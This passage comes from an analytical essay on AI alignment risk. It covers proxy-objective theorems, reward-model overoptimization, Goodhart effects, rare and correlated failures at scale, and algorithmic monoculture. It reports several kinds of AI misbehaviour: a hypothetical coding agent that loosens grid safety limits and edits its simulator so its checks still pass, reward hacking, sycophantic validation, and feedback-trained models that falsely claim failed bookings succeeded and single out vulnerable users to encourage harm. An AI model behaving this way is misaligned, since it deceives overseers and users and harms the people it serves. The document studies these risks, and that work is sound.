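*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models this remedy. In the model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world. A function *f* gives the human value of each possible state of the world, and *g* gives the agent's value for that state. Any *g* that passes the test counts as a proxy for *f*.

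In this model, an optimizer takes a starting probability for each state, the function *g* and a level of power *k*, and returns new probabilities. At *k* = 0 it must leave the probabilities unchanged. As *k* grows, the expected value of *g* must never fall, and in the limit nearly all the probability must lie on states where *g* is close to its maximum. One optimizer that meets these conditions multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*^(*kg*) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

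A value function *g* is catastrophic if, for every such optimizer and every starting distribution, expected human value approaches its minimum as *k* grows without limit. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends at or below some number η. Both terms are relative to the states in the model, so a proxy can be catastrophic even if the worst available state is only a late train.

The simplest version of the model has *N* states with values from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). To pass the test, the proxy *g* may differ from people's ratings *f* on at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which people rate no state as a perfect 1 and do not rate all states equally. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if and only if β ≥ 1/*N*, which means the test allows an error on at least one state. One such proxy is a copy of *f* with the value of the worst state changed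 to 1. That state then scores higher than any other, so a strong enough optimizer will reach it.

In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People prefer both trains to go straight. A turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
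| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four start equally likely, expected human value is 0.5. Under the exponential optimizer, it falls to about 0.26 at *k* = 10 and 0.006 at *k* = 50.

The result is less severe when people rate more states as perfect. Suppose they rate *m* states as perfect and their ratings take at least three different values. By Theorem 4.2, a catastrophic proxy must then misjudge at least *m* + 1 states, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on a perfect state that the agent also rates as perfect. If half of all states are perfect, the agent must misjudge more than half of all states. The theorem rules out only proxies that are catastrophic under every optimizer, so a proxy with fewer errors could still do badly under some optimizers.

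### Stricter tests and fuller objectives

Real states of the world differ by degrees, so the paper also covers a continuous world, in which a state might be the positions of many atoms in a box. The test now draws states at random and requires that *f* and *g* rarely differ by more than a set tolerance. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test no matter how small the tolerance or how rare the permitted disagreements. The proof constructs *g* by adding a thin spike to *f* at the worst state, so that *g* reaches its maximum there. A thin enough spike keeps the chance of sampling it below any given limit.

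This argument depends on spikes being able to be arbitrarily steep. If training could produce only functions with a limited slope, and the test sampled every region of the world, any spike would have a minimum width and a strict enough test would find it. But a region of fixed width takes up a tiny share of a world with thousands of dimensions, so the test might have to be too strict to be practical.

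An objective can also include everything people value but weigh it wrongly. In the paper's third version, the agent's objective includes the same attributes people value, and more of each is always better by both measures. The agent will end on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. By Theorem 6.1, an η-catastrophic proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. In the paper's example, an agent buys ingredients for a restaurant, and its objective includes the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong relative weights, it may maximize the number of meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

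How wrong the exchange rate must be to do serious damage depends on the case. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, where the best possible utility is about 6.64, an agent that gives beauty half its proper weight ends at about 6.47, a loss of less than 3%. Beauty falls to 0 only if the agent gives it less than about a nineteenth of its proper weight, and utility is then 4.25, the same as if the objective had omitted beauty. A moderate error in the weights therefore does little damage here even under complete optimization, unlike a single error about the railway.

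### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent to pursue. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Rewarding a coding agent for keeping a power grid running sets such an objective, but training a model to imitate people's actions does not.

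They measure catastrophe against two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do while knowing nothing about its environment or its designer's preferences, like an untrained neural network. The second is the best result from a capable agent that understands its environment but pursues an objective unrelated to those preferences. They assume the second is typically much worse, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

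An ignorant agent is safer than a competent one because causing harm such as a blackout takes competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and stay down, and a coding agent acting at random will struggle to get a single change accepted. In one example of how a competent agent could cause a blackout, designers reward it for reducing the number of outages on the grid and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

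Under Theorem 1, the objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences to keep performance above the threshold. The quantity *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer among those an unrelated objective would produce. The quantity *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. When *p* is small, the designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unreachable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

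Other assumptions give much smaller numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated objective yields 0.001, and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a phone can store. The requirement becomes impractical only if good outcomes are astronomically rare or *p* is far smaller than one in a billion.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form groups and the agent generalizes perfectly within each group. They argue that a designer might still have to identify millions or billions of safe groups. But the second version still allows no inference between groups, and people's values have more structure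 than that. Someone who objects to blackouts in one city will usually object to them in another.

By contrast, their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximizes its proxy but is penalized for departing from uninformed behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure lets the agent do better than an uninformed one, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Too little capability forgoes this benefit, but beyond a certain point more capability does harm. The theorem does not identify the right level of pressure for any actual system.

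### From what can happen to what does

All these results concern what is possible or what happens in the limit. In a finite search, the risk from an equally accurate objective can depend heavily on how hard the agent pursues it. Suppose the railway is extended to 20 switches with two positions each, which gives 1,048,576 configurations, and the agent misjudges exactly one of them, a crash that it rates above everything else. If it draws 100 configurations at random and chooses the one it rates highest, the chance of the crash is about 1 in 10,500. If it draws a million, the chance is about 61%.

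The results also don't show that training tends to produce such an objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* itself calls its spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and says that the most natural proxies that pass a strong test will probably be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, but the paper notes that, under the usual mathematical measure of simplicity, the choice of reference computer can make a given function as likely or unlikely as one wishes.

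Errors might still occur where they do harm more often than chance would predict. Developers test a model mostly on ordinary situations, so its errors may be concentrated in rare situations that nobody sampled, and a powerful optimizer may steer toward those. This is a reason for concern about strong optimizers, but whether present language models are under enough optimization pressure to have this problem needs to be measured.

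### What overoptimization looks like in language models

Overoptimization begins when raising the proxy score starts to lower true value. True value is hard to observe, so researchers commonly replace human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treat its scores as the true value. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices, then track the gold score as they optimize a language model against the proxy.

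Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence, then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization pressure a given amount of feedback can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and used the gold model to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The improvement in gold score was roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*),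 where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on divergence. The formula fitted the data closely (*R*² of 97% to 99%).

Under this formula, the smaller of *K* and log *M* limits how much the model can improve. When *K* is small, the model cannot move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Raising *K* well above log *M* brings no further improvement and risks letting the model exploit the proxy's errors. More feedback raises the limit slowly, by only about a quarter when the number of comparisons goes from 3,000 to 300,000.

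Retraining the reward model also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between updating the reward model with new feedback and optimizing the language model against it. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round as the reward model came closer to the true preferences. But some ways of choosing the language model's starting point for each round often failed to undo early overoptimization. The gains from such retraining also diminish over successive rounds, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

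The survey finds overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in direct preference optimization and in systems that generate several answers and select the best. It concludes that optimization systematically drives models towards whatever the evaluator cannot detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an inaccurate proxy can still be harmless. If it always overstates the true reward by the same amount, it ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which finds that as optimization increases, true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

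The training method also matters. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm overoptimized a small proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons. A method that discourages answers unlike those in the reward model's training data raised both the proxy score and the gold score throughout the run. A longer run might have ended differently, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimizing an imperfect proxy always leads to a decline in the gold score.

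Overoptimization is one form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. It can happen without any change to the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi (2026) in which an automated search revised a prompt. One revision imitated the wording of the expected reasoning, which raised a measure of how well the system's reasoning matched it from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not improve. The score alone would have suggested a great success, although this case shows a failure to improve rather than a loss.

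These findings support premise 2 only in part. The models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a model whose gold score has fallen from its peak may still be better than it was before training. The gold score also comes from another model that rates single answers, so it doesn't capture the later effects that human raters miss. Marklund and colleagues observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign.

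### Rare errors and large ones

Whether pursuing a proxy harder hurts depends heavily on how its largest errors are distributed. Adult height has a light-tailed distribution, with extremes so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, and a few people own thousands of times the average. If a proxy's errors are distributed like wealth, the very highest-scoring options will mostly be ones with enormous errors.

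El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as selection is increasingly restricted to the options with the highest measured scores. They first assume the error is independent of the goal. If both follow normal distributions, which have light tails, the measure slowly becomes less informative among the top options, but the goal keeps rising. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law, the goal first rises and then falls back to the average for options chosen at random.

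When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting strongly on it can backfire even if it correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. That fraction is nearly half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their rough formula allows selecting about one option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99 before the measure stops being useful.

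But "counterproductive" here means worse than choosing less selectively. If the error is independent of what people value, choosing among options that score above a cutoff never makes the average outcome worse than choosing at random. A better option needs less error in its favor to pass the cutoff, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Heavy tails alone can therefore remove all the benefit of optimization, but the average outcome can fall below that of random choice only if the errors are related to what people value.

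Dependence between the goal and the error can be very damaging. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, yet the goal falls without limit because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and stronger selection drives the goal to its minimum. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what happens when the two are independent. They also show that the goal keeps rising, even if it is correlated with the error, when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

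El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the algorithm that scored highest on it had a true score of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They do not regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates how a test on fixed data can miss harm that arises because a system changes its users.

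Actual reward models seem to have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and the larger also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only inputs that scored modestly higher and were extremely improbable as answers.

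Light tails alone do not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy's errors in that experiment were related to true quality, since answers that exploit the proxy may have features people dislike. They also give a case in which strong optimization fails to improve true quality even though the tails are light and the proxy is unbiased. For a chatbot, this could happen if a rating model judged terrible and excellent answers perfectly but made large random errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores would go to mediocre answers that the model overrated by chance, and strong optimization would make the chatbot mediocre.

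### Ways to limit the pressure, and what they cost

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance when optimizing a proxy will start to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The first claim is sound for deployed systems. Aouad and colleagues could see where improvement stopped because they had a gold model, but no gold model exists for the welfare of a society. The paper also treats a proxy that works against the developer's intent as the plausible default, because it considers the conditions for better outcomes narrow. The evidence on reward models is too mixed to support this. Not knowing when harm will start is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a given system will reach that point.

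The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, such as the pretrained version, limits how hard the objective is pursued but also reduces the possible improvement. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, where answer quality follows a normal distribution, a limit of *K* on divergence from the reference model (in natural units) caps the average gain at √(2*K*) standard deviations. A limit of 2 allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and doubling that gain requires raising the limit to 8.

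The penalty can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high average score while hardly departing from the reference model. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score, so its true performance may be no better than before. Capping the scores would prevent this but would distort some tasks. In their example, an agent that trades shares would lose its incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

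A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits pressure more directly. It chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it would be if the choice were random among all actions. On the railway with 20 switches, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks at random from the roughly 10,500 highest-rated configurations, so the chance of the crash is about 1 in 10,500, whereas a maximizer would choose the crash every time.

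The quantilizer gives up the best results in exchange for this protection. If the value of actions follows a normal distribution and the proxy is accurate, a random choice from the top 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million actions averages about 4.9. The protection also depends on harmful actions being rare to begin with. If 1% of all actions are harmful and those actions score highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will always choose one of them.

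Even a very low risk per choice may be too high for a widely used system. If a railway sets its switches once a day, and each setting has a 1 in 10,500 chance of causing a crash, it would have a crash about once every 29 years on average. At the same odds, a system that makes 100 million choices a day would fail about 9,500 times a day.

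## How rare and shared failures add up across many users

Premise 3 is that wide deployment makes the damage societal. The simplest argument for it is that even a small failure rate produces many failures over an enormous number of uses.

### What the multiplication proves

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *N* uses, the expected number of failures is *Np*. If the failures are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI reportedly gave for ChatGPT in September 2026, and each has one conversation a week.

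| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures per week | Chance of at least one in a week | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.12 | 11% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0012 | 0.1% | 6% |

The failure rate would have to be under about 1 in 6 trillion to keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, so some gross harm is close to certain.

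Großmann relies partly on this calculation when he argues that tail risks, meaning rare but bad events, dominate at scale. But scale multiplies the ordinary conversations too. Suppose one conversation in a million wastes eight hours of the user's time, and every other conversation saves a minute. Each week, users would lose 9,600 hours and gain about 20 million. With ten times as many users, both numbers would be ten times larger, so their ratio would be the same.

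More severe failures, however, could make the net effect harmful. If each of the 1,200 weekly failures killed someone, the time saved would equal only about 29 lifetimes of 80 years. The harm would far outweigh the benefit, as it would with a million users and roughly one death a week. As long as the average effect of a conversation stays the same, the number of conversations changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad.

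Scale can turn a beneficial system into a harmful one only if harm grows faster than use. Großmann's two other reasons for worrying about tail risks describe ways this could happen. An AI system that copies itself could spread one failure to many other systems, and competition may favour systems that perform well or persist at the expense of alignment. He considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough and agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but replies that rare failures accumulate, spread and get amplified. Accumulation alone doesn't refute the objection, because benefits accumulate too. Spreading and amplification could, but they depend on what the systems can do and how they interact, so a large number of users isn't enough to show that either will happen.

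The chance of at least one failure matters in itself when a single failure would be a disaster for society, such as a chatbot enabling someone to release a pathogen. An 11% weekly chance of that would be intolerable, however many other people the chatbot helped.

### What developers have measured

The rates developers have published for some kinds of risky conversation are far higher than one in a million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common signs of mental health emergencies and emotional reliance are among ChatGPT's users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic at the time.

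Sharma and colleagues looked for "situational disempowerment", which occurs when an interaction leads someone to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does next, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates severe potential for reality distortion. They classed disempowerment as actualized only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted.

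| Measure | Rate | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | The user's condition |
| OpenAI: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | The user's condition |
| OpenAI: signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | The user's relationship with the chatbot |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 conversations | The user's condition |
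| Sharma and colleagues: severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% of conversations | A risky exchange |
| Sharma and colleagues: actualized reality distortion | 0.048% of conversations | Signs that the user adopted a false belief |
| Sharma and colleagues: actualized action distortion | 0.018% of conversations | Signs that the user took an action they did not endorse |

At OpenAI's rates, 840,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Some people would be in both groups. These numbers measure how often distress appears in conversations. They don't measure how often chatbots cause it, and people were in distress long before chatbots existed.

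Estimating how much harm the model causes to people in distress requires two more rates: how often it responds badly to them, and how often a bad response leaves them worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. OpenAI published partial evidence on the first. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut undesired responses in recent use by 65% to 80% across the three areas, but it gave no absolute rate for real traffic. In a deliberately difficult test on suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied with OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.8 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that tended to provoke bad responses. It published nothing on the second rate. The calculation should also include any benefit from good responses to people who would otherwise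 have talked to nobody.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about three in five of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

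The study of Claude comes closer to measuring what the model contributes. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of users' existing beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Sharma and colleagues describe users who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The same calculation gives 48,000 with signs of actualized reality distortion if that chatbot and its users resembled Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues do not assume.

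They regard the actualized rates as probable lower bounds, since a user who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But even an actualized case does not show that the model caused the false belief, because the study has no comparison group and many users already held the belief when they arrived. The classification is also rough. A language model assigned the ratings, and more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale from none to severe.

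Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or become more willing to confide in a chatbot, and the researchers do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

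### Why shared errors do not average out

The chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent, but the expected number is *Np* either way. Suppose the failure rate averages one in a billion, but every failure comes from a flaw that appears in one model version out of 100 and affects one in 10 million of that version's conversations. The expected number is still 1.2 a week, but 99 of the versions cause no failures and the flawed one causes about 120 a week. Before anyone knows which version is in use, the chance of any failure in a given week is about 1%, compared with 70% if failures were independent.

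If the average failure rate stays the same, a shared cause makes it less likely that any failure will occur, but more failures occur together when one does. An argument for inevitable harm therefore cannot rely on the formula for independent failures to show that harm is nearly certain and also on simultaneous failures to show that it is severe.

Language models do have shared causes of failure, because millions of people use the same version. In 2025, for instance, an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic for all its users until OpenAI withdrew the update. A formula for the variance of an average shows why such errors matter to institutions. Suppose each of *N* decisions has an error with variance *s*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is

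*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

As the number of decisions, *N*, grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below *rs*².

Suppose 30 million taxpayers ask a chatbot how much they owe and pay what it tells them. The errors have a standard deviation of £1,000 and are as likely to be too high as too low. If they are independent, they almost cancel out, and the government's total revenue is typically off by about £5.5 million. If the correlation between any two people's errors is just 0.04, the average error has a standard deviation of about £200, and revenue is typically off by about £6 billion. One shared misreading of a new tax rule could produce that correlation, hidden among much larger errors specific to each person. At this correlation, the errors in even a billion decisions average out no better than those in 1/0.04 = 25 independent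 ones.

Each taxpayer's own error is typically £1,000 in both cases. Correlated errors also harm a shared institution, because a treasury can ignore a £5.5 million shortfall but not a £6 billion one. A fair assessment would compare this with the advice people would otherwise have used, since human accountants read the same guidebooks and can all misread the same rule.

### Different models, similar mistakes

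Spreading questions across competing models protects people only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

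Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

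A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If 15 models each had a 75% chance of being right and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so correlated errors may not explain all of the shortfall.

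These numbers can easily overstate the problem. Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. Agreement between errors can also rise while identical errors become rarer. Suppose two models each get 40% of questions wrong, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong answer half the time when both fail. They make the same mistake on 8% of questions. If their error rates fall to 10% and their agreement rises to 80%, they make the same mistake on only 0.8%. But if the improved models fail on exactly the same questions, they make the same mistake on 8%, so the gain in accuracy has not reduced shared mistakes. Estimating shared mistakes therefore requires knowing how often models fail on the same questions, as well as how often their wrong answers agree.

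### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Shared errors can cause a loss even when nothing unusual happens and the shared system is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but the two humans err independently. The loss is in welfare, the total value of the people hired.

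The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to want an independent opinion. Second, that firm must do better on average when the first firm used a less accurate ranking and so left better candidates available. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to human evaluation whatever the other firm does, even though both would be better off if both used humans.

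Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A human evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

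| The firm's choice | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever evaluator the other firm uses, so both adopt it and each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would have got if both had kept their human evaluators. They do worse because sharing an algorithm removes the second chance that an independent evaluator gives an overlooked candidate. The best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time with two human evaluators and 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm, because when the algorithm ranks her last, both firms use that ranking.

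The loss in this example is less than 0.5%, but the theorem does not specify how large such losses are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, total welfare when every firm chooses its advice selfishly is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. No better general bound is possible.

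They call this reassuring. A guarantee that society keeps at least half the available value is weak comfort on its own, but it covers the worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller. The guarantee compares selfish choices with the best possible ones rather than with the world before the algorithm. It therefore limits ideal loss in Neth's sense, but doesn't establish whether anyone is worse off than before.

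The bound has one condition that is very important for minimally aligned systems. Roughly, each source of advice must be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Most familiar kinds of random noise satisfy this. A systematic bias, such as a ranking that usually places good candidates with foreign degrees below worse ones, can violate it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as the violation grows and that, with an arbitrary violation, the loss has no limit. An unmentioned attribute could produce such a bias if the algorithm consistently undervalued people who had it.

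Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas in a simulated job market with real résumés and job descriptions, in which language models ranked the applicants. In one version, each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% received none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75% would receive none, since all the interviews would go to the same quarter of applicants. The researchers note that some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

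In a second version, each person could accept only one job. Firms that all shared one model were less likely to hire the best applicants than firms in the other language-model markets. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models' decisions were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more in the shared-model market, since a person whom every firm wanted could choose between offers. The shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. A person who sent 30 was about twice as likely to find a job as a person who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

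Monoculture in this market therefore hurts some people, helps others and has a mixed effect on firms. The simulation is small, with at most 60 applicants and 30 firms, and its measure of who was truly best depends on the researchers' ratings. Wide use of one system may do more or less damage in fields where people don't compete for a limited number of places. For example, a shared error in medical advice can harm some patients without benefiting others.

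### When the harm falls on a few

A failure rate is an average over conversations, and very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes badly and everyone has 1,000 conversations. If the failures fall at random, people average one bad conversation each, which most of them can easily get over. If the failures depend entirely on who the user is, one person in 1,000 has nothing but bad conversations.

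Real failures seem to lie in between. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. It was also more common among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it.

Training on user feedback could make such concentration worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, that gave some of its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what these users liked. The conversations involved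 therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool had failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This matches premise 2, with user approval as the proxy objective. The model sacrificed honesty and the user's health when they conflicted with approval.

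The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These "gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average feedback rewards this split because the model gains extra approval from the 2% without losing the approval of the other 98%.

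Such a model can look harmless on standard tests. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement and made the model look better on the tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking conversations, this sometimes led the model to stop lying about bookings and start talking users out of making them, which is a subtler fault.

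Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they chose situations in which they expected manipulation to appear. Their models are small by today's standards, although they found the same pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model. Real people may also reveal their susceptibility less clearly than a written background does, although the researchers report that the targeting persisted when the background did not describe the user as gullible. The experiment shows that models trained this way can find a susceptible minority, but not how large that minority is among real users, because the researchers chose the 2% figure themselves. If the share were 2%, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 24 million susceptible ones, even though the average user would notice nothing.

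Real feedback contains at least some of the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average for rated conversations. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs also gave more approval than average, but those whose actions or value judgments showed signs of distortion, often including regret, gave less.

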